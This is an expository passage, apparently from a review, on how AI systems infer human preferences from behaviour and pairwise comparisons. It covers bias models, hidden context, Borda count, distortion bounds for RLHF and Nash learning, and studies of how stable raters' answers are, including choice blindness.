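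In one test, an agent chose the doughnut shop twice and took a detour to the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues put the probability that the agent prefers the café at 59%, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the café.

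That is too close to an even split to show that most people reason this way. In another experiment, which included evidence that the agent liked the café, people rated explanations based on temptation highest. The method assumes that the model includes the person's real bias. It also measures success against human judgement, so it adopts the shared assumptions that people use to interpret one another.

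Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, avoid listing a person's biases by training a neural network to imitate her planner. They still have to assume that she plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that they know her rewards in some tasks or that she is close to optimal. When they assume she is close to optimal, they first train the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjust it to fit her behaviour.

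Tests of the method used simulated agents moving around small grids. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. By acting on the inferred reward function, a new agent could obtain an average of 90% of the maximum reward when some rewards were known, and 86% when the network started from an optimal planner. The average was 80% for a similar network that assumed random mistakes and 67% for one that assumed no mistakes.

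When Shah and colleagues left out the optimal starting point, the figure fell to 3%. Yet this version correctly predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. This matches Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that, without an assumption about rationality, a learner can predict a person's actions well and still infer a nearly worthless reward function.

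Shah and colleagues conclude that the imprecision of neural networks outweighs the benefit of learning an agent's biases. For an optimal agent, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. Their full results are more favourable to learning, since the exact model averaged only 72% over all twelve kinds of agent. This average was low because the model did very badly with several agents that made random mistakes.

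If the learner has a correct model of a person's bias, it can sometimes infer more about her values from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path does not show which one she prefers. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. To use this evidence correctly, the learner has to model her as optimistic. If it modelled her as rational, it would infer that the reward was worth the risk and so overestimate the reward.

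### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. For example, a commuter new to a city may try several routes before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from their behaviour under two different assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that her average loss per trip, compared with always taking the best route, shrinks towards zero. The assistant can then recommend the route she took last, and its total loss will exceed hers by at most a small constant. But no method can reliably recover how strongly she prefers one route to another. If she soon takes the park route every day, it may be slightly better for her or far better.

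The stronger assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and that her reward estimates approach the true rewards. Once the assistant fixes the zero point of the scale, it can infer how much better one route is than another from how often she takes each. Both assumptions require her mistakes to fade, so neither covers a habit she never breaks.

### Intervening instead of watching

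A lasting bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks an option, sees whether it turns out well and updates her beliefs. Suppose a commuter's walk through the park is pleasant on half of all mornings, but she perceives 40% of the unpleasant walks as pleasant. The walk then seems pleasant to her on 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of mornings. She will choose exactly as an unbiased commuter with the same starting beliefs would if the walk really were pleasant on 70% of mornings. An assistant that sees only their choices cannot tell the two commuters apart, however long it watches.

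Biechy and colleagues propose making an option fail several times in a row, which can reveal confirmation bias. A person with this bias discounts bad outcomes more the surer she is that the option is good, so she keeps choosing it, while an unbiased user soon gives up. In their simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to distinguish biased from unbiased users with about 95% accuracy. A gentler version, which forced failures only when users chose the option themselves, took 27 rounds and imposed about 10 failures on the average unbiased user.

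The test does not work if the user sometimes perceives good outcomes as bad but never the reverse, and does so whatever she believes, because forced failures then reveal nothing. Biechy and colleagues have not tested the method on people, and they say 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users. They also argue that systems should never fabricate outcomes and that any such test needs the person's consent.

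Intervening does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's argument either. It only produces more behaviour, and their argument holds even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. The test works because its designers assume that the user fits one of two models. If the commuter keeps returning to the park after 16 miserable walks, the test classifies her as biased, but she may value being there in any weather.

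## What is lost when many people's comparisons are pooled

When developers pool many raters' answers to train one reward model, they often don't record who gave which answer. Even if every rater knows what she wants and answers honestly, the fitted model may not match any one rater's preferences.

### Hidden context

Suppose a city builds one route assistant for all its commuters and asks thousands of them to compare routes. Some are pushing prams and others are late for work, but the reward model's only input is the route. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, the day or the instructions she received.

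In one example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but some students never find out how they could afford college.

An option's utility is its score for one particular person, whereas the reward model fits a single score to everyone's answers. Pooling is harmless when people's utilities scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank the options by average utility. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because a few people care about it enormously and the rest hardly at all.

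### Borda count

In general, the fitted scores put options in the same order as a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. If everyone ranks all the options, we get the same order by giving an option one point each time someone ranks it above another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, an option with a higher Borda count always gets a higher fitted score.

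Suppose 55 of 100 commuters rank route A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A. If a route gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, A scores 110, B scores 145 and C scores 45. B therefore comes first, although A beats both B and C by 55 to 45 in pairwise comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model has only one score per option, so it cannot reproduce all three results at once. Minimising the loss makes it match each option's total wins instead. For every option a,

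sum over other options b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of the share of people who prefer a to b.

The left side grows with r(a), so an option with more wins gets a higher score. In the example, B's score is 0.53 above A's, and A's is 0.99 above C's. The fitted model predicts that B beats A in 63% of comparisons, but B wins 45%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation produces the same ranking.

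B may be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. Suppose the 45 give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0, and the 55 give A a utility of 1. If the 55 give B 0.9, its average is 0.945, above A's 0.55. If they give B only 0.1, its average is 0.505 and A is better. The rankings are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

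The result also depends on which options the developers show. C is nobody's favourite, but B leads only because of the comparisons with C. If developers draw both options in each pair at random, with A and B equally common, A comes first when C makes up less than a tenth of the draws. Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could matter by estimating different groups' utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Showing some answer options more often than others could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136.

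Borda count can also reward dishonest answers. If the 55 commuters who want A falsely claim to prefer C to B, the totals become 110 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C, and A wins.

Hidden context can also come from the developers' own instructions. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts. A model trained on all the data did so for 25.1%.

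They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that range. This reduced the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range is a sign that raters' judgments conflict, but it does not explain why.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose by learning from pooled comparisons. They use a ratio from the theory of voting:

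distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of what the method chooses.

A method's distortion is the worst value of this ratio over all possible populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had, and a distortion of 1 means that no population loses any. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and a shared β.

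If each person answers only one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof uses a small group with intense preferences. Suppose 20 commuters in 100 give route A a utility of 1 and every other route 0, while the other 80 give A 0 and every other route 0.1. With β = 5, the 20 choose A over another route 99.3% of the time, and the 80 choose the other route 62.2% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and comparisons between the other routes also split evenly because nobody prefers one of them to another. No method can pick out A from these results, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other route is 0.08.

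Pooling loses information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choice probability only about four times as far from 50%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The bound also rises with β, because people with a higher β make fewer errors, so their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

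Some methods come closer to the bound than others. If the system may choose any option, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It keeps this guarantee when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. Under the same constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, but this requires most comparisons to involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers come from the original model.

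A method with a better worst-case guarantee can still make the worse choice in some cases. In the example with 100 commuters, Nash learning would pick route A, which beats both other routes, and RLHF would pick route B. Either route could have the higher average utility.

Distortion also takes average utility as the aim, which requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Giving everyone the same β makes this comparison by assumption, so a commuter who answers very consistently counts as having strong preferences, even if she is only more careful than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine utilities as a social and political question.

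Rankings from a single person can cause similar losses if the system must use one strategy for requests it cannot tell apart, such as the commuter's on hurried and relaxed mornings. According to *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, the worst-case distortion then grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free rankings.

### What a 50–50 split can mean

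Before developers decide how to combine people's preferences, they need to know whether people really disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) examine this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Suppose half of all answers favour the park route and half favour the main road. The table shows three populations that would produce this split. In the last, people with no strict preference must still pick a route, and they pick at random.

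| Population | Answers for the park | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, changes her answer | "No strict preference", when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices can reveal only the first two columns of figures, which are the same in every row, so collecting more of these choices cannot help distinguish the rows.

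The theorem covers mixtures of these cases too. Count an answer for the park as +1, one for the main road as −1 and no strict preference as 0, and let m be the average answer that a given person would give. Then μ is the average of m over everyone, τ is the variance of m between people, and α is the average probability of having no strict preference. The share of forced choices for the park is (1 + μ)/2, so it determines μ. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

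α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

With a 50–50 split, μ is 0, and the only restriction is that τ and α add up to at most 1.

Asking the same person twice determines τ, because firm preferences make two people disagree more often than one person disagrees with herself:

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person changes her answer) = τ/2.

Suppose two people disagree half the time, but a person asked twice changes her answer 20% of the time. The gap between these rates is 0.3, so τ is 0.6. These rates could arise, for example, if 60% of people were split equally between two camps that never change their answers and the other 40% answered at random.

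Repeating a comparison does not show whether those 40% waver or have no strict preference. Letting people abstain does, because α is then the share who abstain. But abstention alone cannot distinguish people who firmly disagree with each other from people who waver, so developers need to repeat comparisons as well as allow abstention.

The three cases call for different responses. If people waver, averaging more answers can show which option they favour overall. If there are two camps, the assistant could give each a different route. If nobody has a strict preference, it could ask a better question or leave the choice open. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three cases with identical anonymous answers. A rule that used only those answers did little better than chance at telling the cases apart. Only repeating questions and letting people abstain, used together, reliably identified all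 three.

These results rest on the idealised assumption that one person's two answers are independent, given her stable preferences. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, she will appear to have a firm preference. Real raters do change some of their answers, but a stable difference between two raters may also mean that they understood the instructions differently. Abstention is ambiguous too, because a person may find the options equally good, be unable to compare them or refuse to answer.

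### Choosing among three options

Another way to detect opposing camps is to show each person three options and ask for the best one. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, call this a ternary preference. The method needs only one answer from each person and has no option for ties.

If utility is a weighted sum of known features, and half the population has certain weights while the other half has exactly the opposite ones, every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. A population that cares about none of the features would give the same pooled answers.

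Suppose a main road has no trees, an avenue has some and a park has twice as many. Half the commuters gain 2 points of utility for each step up in trees, and the other half lose 2. Offered all three routes, with β = 1, the tree lovers choose the park 87% of the time, the avenue 12% and the main road 2%. For the other half, the park and main road percentages are swapped. Together, the commuters choose the avenue about 12% of the time and each of the other routes about 44%. Commuters who did not care about trees would choose each route a third of the time, so the avenue's low share shows that there are two groups with opposite preferences.

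Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an economics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that choices among three or more options can determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the options vary enough and that which options a person sees does not depend on her preferences. Many pairwise answers from the same person would also reveal her weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

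The theorem depends on people choosing among several options according to the Boltzmann-rational formula. If they avoid a middle option for some other reason, the learner will infer camps that do not exist. Choices among three options also don't show whether someone wavers or has no strict preference, since either way she may pick each option a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one answer from each user. Language models trained on preferences among three options predicted the choices of the two opposite personalities with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. Models trained on plentiful data labelled with the true personalities reached 76% and 77%. Adding a third option therefore improved accuracy, but most of the gap between the models trained on pairs and those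 trained on labelled data remained.

### Recovering the strength of preferences

Knowing that people disagree does not show which side cares more. In the earlier example, 20 commuters in 100 strongly prefer route A and 80 mildly prefer the other route. If each answers the same question twice, about 31% pick A both times and about 31% pick the other route both times. This shows that people differ, but the result is the same for both sides. If each answers three times, about 24% pick A every time and 19% pick the other route every time, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people with mild ones.

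Aiyer and Shao (2026) turn this idea into a general method in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Let p be the probability that a person picks A. The difference between her utilities for A and the other option, multiplied by β, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k.

Here p^k is the probability that she picks option A k times in a row, so k answers from each person are enough to estimate the terms up to k. The remaining terms shrink quickly. Ranking options by average utility therefore requires a number of repeats per person that grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, but one of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average.

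Their proofs assume that β is known and the same for everyone, and that answers to repeated questions are independent. Existing datasets also contain few repeated questions. LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes per user, and a user's votes were rarely on the same pair.

Shirali and colleagues' correction to direct preference optimisation needs less information, only two answers from the same person for each entry in the dataset. It estimates how much utilities vary between people and brings the resulting policy closer to the one with the highest average utility, but does not guarantee reaching that policy.

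Shirali and colleagues also consider the case where one person of every type answers each question. The odds that they all pick the first option rather than all picking the second are the product of their individual odds, so the logarithm of these odds is the sum of their utility differences, which is proportional to the average difference. A method that trains the language model directly can find the best policy from these unanimous answers. But with more than three types, they prove that any such method must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding these comparisons but requires more resources.

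A system that knows something about its users can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as cyclists and parents. With one comparison per person, the method achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Knowing people's groups helps most when members of a group share a favourite. If membership reveals nothing about preferences, the original bound still applies.

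### Pooled records of behaviour

Anonymous records of behaviour have the same fault. If half of a city's commuters always take the park and half always take the main road, the pooled trips split 50–50, and IRL would assign the two routes equal reward for everyone. Google's route model learned from anonymous trips, so its rewards also describe a mixture of drivers.

A record of one commuter's routes can separate the two camps without asking her anything, because she faces the same choice every working day. But the conditions vary. If she goes through the park when it is dry and takes the main road when it rains, a learner that ignores the weather will infer that she wavers between them.

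A traveller also can't abstain, because she has to get to work. If she has no strict preference between the routes, her trips may look just like those of someone who wavers. Pooled trips have one advantage over pooled pairwise comparisons, because travellers often choose among three or more routes. Their choices could reveal groups with opposing preferences even if the data doesn't record who made each trip, provided the learner knows which routes each person considered.

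## How stable people's answers to comparison questions are

Suppose the assistant shows the commuter the park route and the main road on Monday, and she picks the park. On Thursday it shows her the same routes and she picks the main road, although nothing about the routes or her week has changed. The Bradley–Terry model treats such a change as random error. Other explanations can also account for it, but developers rarely see the evidence for them because they usually ask each question only once.

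### What can lie behind an answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research in psychology and political science, which suggests at least four things that could explain the commuter's answer.

She may have a stable preference, which she would express again next week or if the question were worded differently. Or she may construct a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind. A photograph of the trees on the screen would then make her think about the walk, while arrival times would make her think about her first meeting. The political scientist John Zaller similarly argued that people hold many considerations for and against a policy, and that their answer depends on which ones are salient at that moment.

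She may also have no preference and answer only because the assistant asked. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, after work by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Finally, she may have a firm preference but understand the question differently from the next person, as when one commuter takes "better" to mean faster and another takes it to mean more pleasant.

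| Behind the answer | If the assistant asks again | If it changes the wording | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable preference | Same answer, except in close calls | Same answer | Learn from it |
| A preference constructed on the spot | May change | Often changes | Vary the wording and treat each answer as weak evidence |
| No preference | Close to chance | Close to chance | Leave the answer out |
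| A different reading of the question | Same answer | May change if the new wording is clearer | Rewrite the question |

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions included details such as the years of life each patient would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the requested answers.

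On the easy pairs, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the larger study, which divided the participants, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Only one pair in the smaller study proved similarly divisive, and there the figure was 10%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of about 10 to 18% for controversial cases.)

Measuring how often people depart from their usual answer makes them look steadier than a single retest would. Someone who departs from it 14% of the time will give different answers about 24% of the time if asked twice (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Participants ranged from perfect consistency to an even split between the two options, and the reported averages and spreads imply that two answers to a hard pair disagreed about one time in five.

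The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the two patients were in priority, as estimated by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's answers. The model predicts more changes when patients are close, so ordinary random error could explain much of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who is indifferent between two patients can pick either one without being inconsistent, though the choice would still matter to the patients. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since participants took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual one, compared with 6 seconds over the others. The number of details to compare does not seem to explain them either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five details, as the hard pairs did.

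The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session to see whether people's priorities changed. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same choice on about 80% of pairs, only about 6 percentage points more than models of two different people. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's priorities precisely. Even when simulated participants followed one fixed rule, their models agreed only 88 to 89% of the time. The rest of the disagreement between a person's sessions may come from changing priorities or from occasional slips, which the simulated participants never made.

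In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest when seven details favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the details were evenly divided.

The participants with the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer details in later sessions. A system should give their later answers more weight if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier answers are the better guide if they had grown tired and stopped reading everything. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices cannot show which happened.

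Another group of 153 people changed both their answers and the importance they gave to different details. Models trained on an individual's answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steadiest one. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that changes at random. But for three of the four sessions used for training, the error rate also rose as more time passed since training. Random slips at a constant rate would not produce that pattern, so some of these people's preferences may have changed.

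In both studies, members of the public judged hypothetical cases over about two weeks at most. Comparisons of chatbot answers are closer to what developers collect, but there is much less retest evidence for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%.

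Participants preferred the same answer again 74% of the time when they had originally called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This fits the kidney results, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so not every changed answer was a reversal.

People can reverse their answer after only a small change of mind. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged the overall similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. These were judgements of similarity rather than preference, but a forced choice would hide how small such shifts are, because a person who moves from slightly favouring the park to slightly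 favouring the main road gives the opposite answer.

### Choice blindness

Other studies test for choice blindness, which is when people fail to notice that someone else has changed their answer. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained choices they had not made.

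Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to the task that raters perform for reward models. Each of 50 people compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer, said the participant had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

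One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. To notice a swap, a person has to remember the text she picked and realise that the text in front of her is different. She can forget the wording of an unfamiliar answer within seconds, even if she had good reasons for choosing it. Some participants who did not report a swap gave explanations that matched the answer they had really chosen. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the explanation explicitly mentioned it, and used language models to classify the explanations. The 91% is therefore better evidence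 that people did not object than that they did not notice.

The experiment tested whether people recognise their choices. Testing whether they make the same choice again would require repeating the questions. But the experiment does cast doubt on the explanations people give. If the commuter picked the park but can just as readily explain why she chose the main road, asking for her reasons is a poor way to check her answer. Wu also cites experiments in which a false record of people's choices affected what they chose later. An assistant that misreports the commuter's earlier answer could therefore change her next one.

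### How much damage wrong labels do

Developers do not normally swap raters' answers, so 91% is not an error rate for training data. To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu reversed some of the answers in Anthropic's public dataset and trained reward models on the altered data.

Reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on new pairs by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. For a small model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger one, when about 33% were. A model trained on less reliable labels should be less confident, so a smaller difference is not a fault in itself. But with 30% of the labels reversed, the small model ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, and its scores depended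 more on the length of an answer.

Errors in close calls affected the small model's rankings more than errors in clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the model ranked 40% of test pairs differently. When Wu reversed the 30% with the largest differences, it ranked 23% differently. This seems worrying because people's answers change most in close calls.

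However, Wu reversed every answer in the selected group, whereas a rater who wavers picks each option about half the time. Evenly split answers correctly indicate that the two options are about equally good. The experiment therefore better shows what happens when something, such as a shared preference for longer answers, consistently leads raters to choose the worse option in close calls. Developers also cannot just avoid close calls, because these are the most informative comparisons, as Boerstler and colleagues note.

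### Changing the wording, or the meaning

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful various requests were.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same reply at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preferences, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real preference that had not yet settled.

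These numbers do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases in which the score had changed. The classification also depends on their judgement, since they counted a change as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference behind it. This largely explains why they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in that category.

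PluriHarms compared people's ratings of three pairs of requests that it treated as equivalent. About 17% of the time, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But one version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, so some people may have seen a real difference. For two harmless questions about executives' education, only 5% of people's ratings differed that much.

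Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. They called raters inconsistent if their ratings of different requests on the same theme varied widely relative to the variation in all their ratings. They did not ask anyone the same question twice for this measure. A rater could therefore count as inconsistent just for giving a low harm rating to a question about preventing self-harm and a high one to a request for methods.

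The more consistent raters rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything on a theme close to 100 has little room to vary. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. The verdicts of small panels clearly depend on who is on them, but this is not evidence that individual raters change their minds.

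Consistency tests also don't detect when raters understand a criterion differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, and each can pass every retest by consistently applying their own meaning. Before treating their disagreement as a difference in preferences, a developer should rewrite the question, for example by asking separately whether an answer is accurate and whether it is complete. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria.

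Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, which Wu links to unstable labels. But some of the disagreement may come from the different questions people were asked. Wu asked participants which answer was better, whereas the original raters had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and a more harmless answer is not always better.

### Choosing and pricing

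People can also give conflicting answers when asked about the same preference in two ways. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied choices between two kinds of gamble. One offers a high chance of a moderate prize, such as an 80% chance of $10, and the other offers a low chance of a large prize, such as a 20% chance of $40. Participants chose between the gambles and then named a price for each, the certain amount they considered equally good.

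Many people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. The opposite combination is much less common. Many psychologists have taken preference reversal as evidence that people construct their preferences to suit the question. It also raises a doubt about Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask raters how much they would pay for a better answer, because those amounts may not match the raters' choices.

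O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that random errors can make stable preferences look like reversals. Suppose everyone really values a gamble at $16, and a researcher asks them to name a price for it and to choose between it and a certain $14. Errors in people's stated prices are typically about $1.50, but errors in their choices are equivalent to about $8. Then 40% of people will choose the $14, but only 9% will name a price below $14. People seem more cautious when they choose than when they name a price, although their preferences are the same in both tasks.

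In this example, most people favour the gamble under both methods. If everyone valued the gamble equally, errors that are equally likely in either direction could not make the majority favour the gamble under one method and the certain amount under the other. But people differ in how much they like risk, and with enough variation in tastes and errors, stable preferences can produce even that result.

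O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70 to 80% of them, more people favoured the safer option when choosing between the options than when naming a price for each. But the results were statistically incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones, even under the researchers' strictest assumptions about errors and differences between people.

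That test misses many inconsistencies because stable preferences can produce such a wide range of group results. When the researchers compared individuals' choices with their own stated prices, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of data. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when naming prices in the other half. This stronger test assumes that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, and some of the rejections may have occurred because that assumption is wrong. The evidence suggests that choosing and pricing often give different results, but it doesn't support the consistent pattern that earlier researchers described.

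### When comparisons are reliable

Comparisons are most reliable when the person answering clearly prefers one option. Many apparent disagreements are about whether the options differ enough to choose between them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a pair a tie. In 63% of the cases where two people gave different verdicts, one had called a tie and the other had picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they usually picked the same one. Forcing them to choose would have turned some of those ties into disagreements about which answer was better.

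Clear criteria also seem to help. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time on average. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but only 0.35 for the arts and 0.37 for daily life. Agreement is not the same as stability, since people with firm preferences can disagree, but it is easier to agree when there are facts to check.

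The evidence that familiarity makes answers more stable is less direct. People have more opportunity to form a stable preference about a route they walk every day than about how to allocate kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently from the public, but they did not test this. Familiarity is also not enough to make answers stable. The people who compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions knew the subject well, yet they did not repeat nearly a third of their preferences three days later.

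The questions that reveal most about values often lack these advantages. Nearly everyone can answer consistently when asked which of two routes is blocked, but the answer reveals little about what they care about. A choice between a beautiful route and a quick one reveals more, but no fact settles it. Developers can still measure how stable such answers are by repeating some of the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of them, with at least 20 others in between. On a project with a $5,000 budget for raters, they estimate that repeating 5% would cost another $250.

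## When behaviour misrepresents what people value

People's actions, like their answers, can misrepresent what they value, and may do so every day for years. The assistant would face this problem if it ignored the commuter's answers and watched where she walks. It might still do better that way, since people's answers can change within days and the wording of a question can't affect her trips.

### Poison, the last apple and the addict

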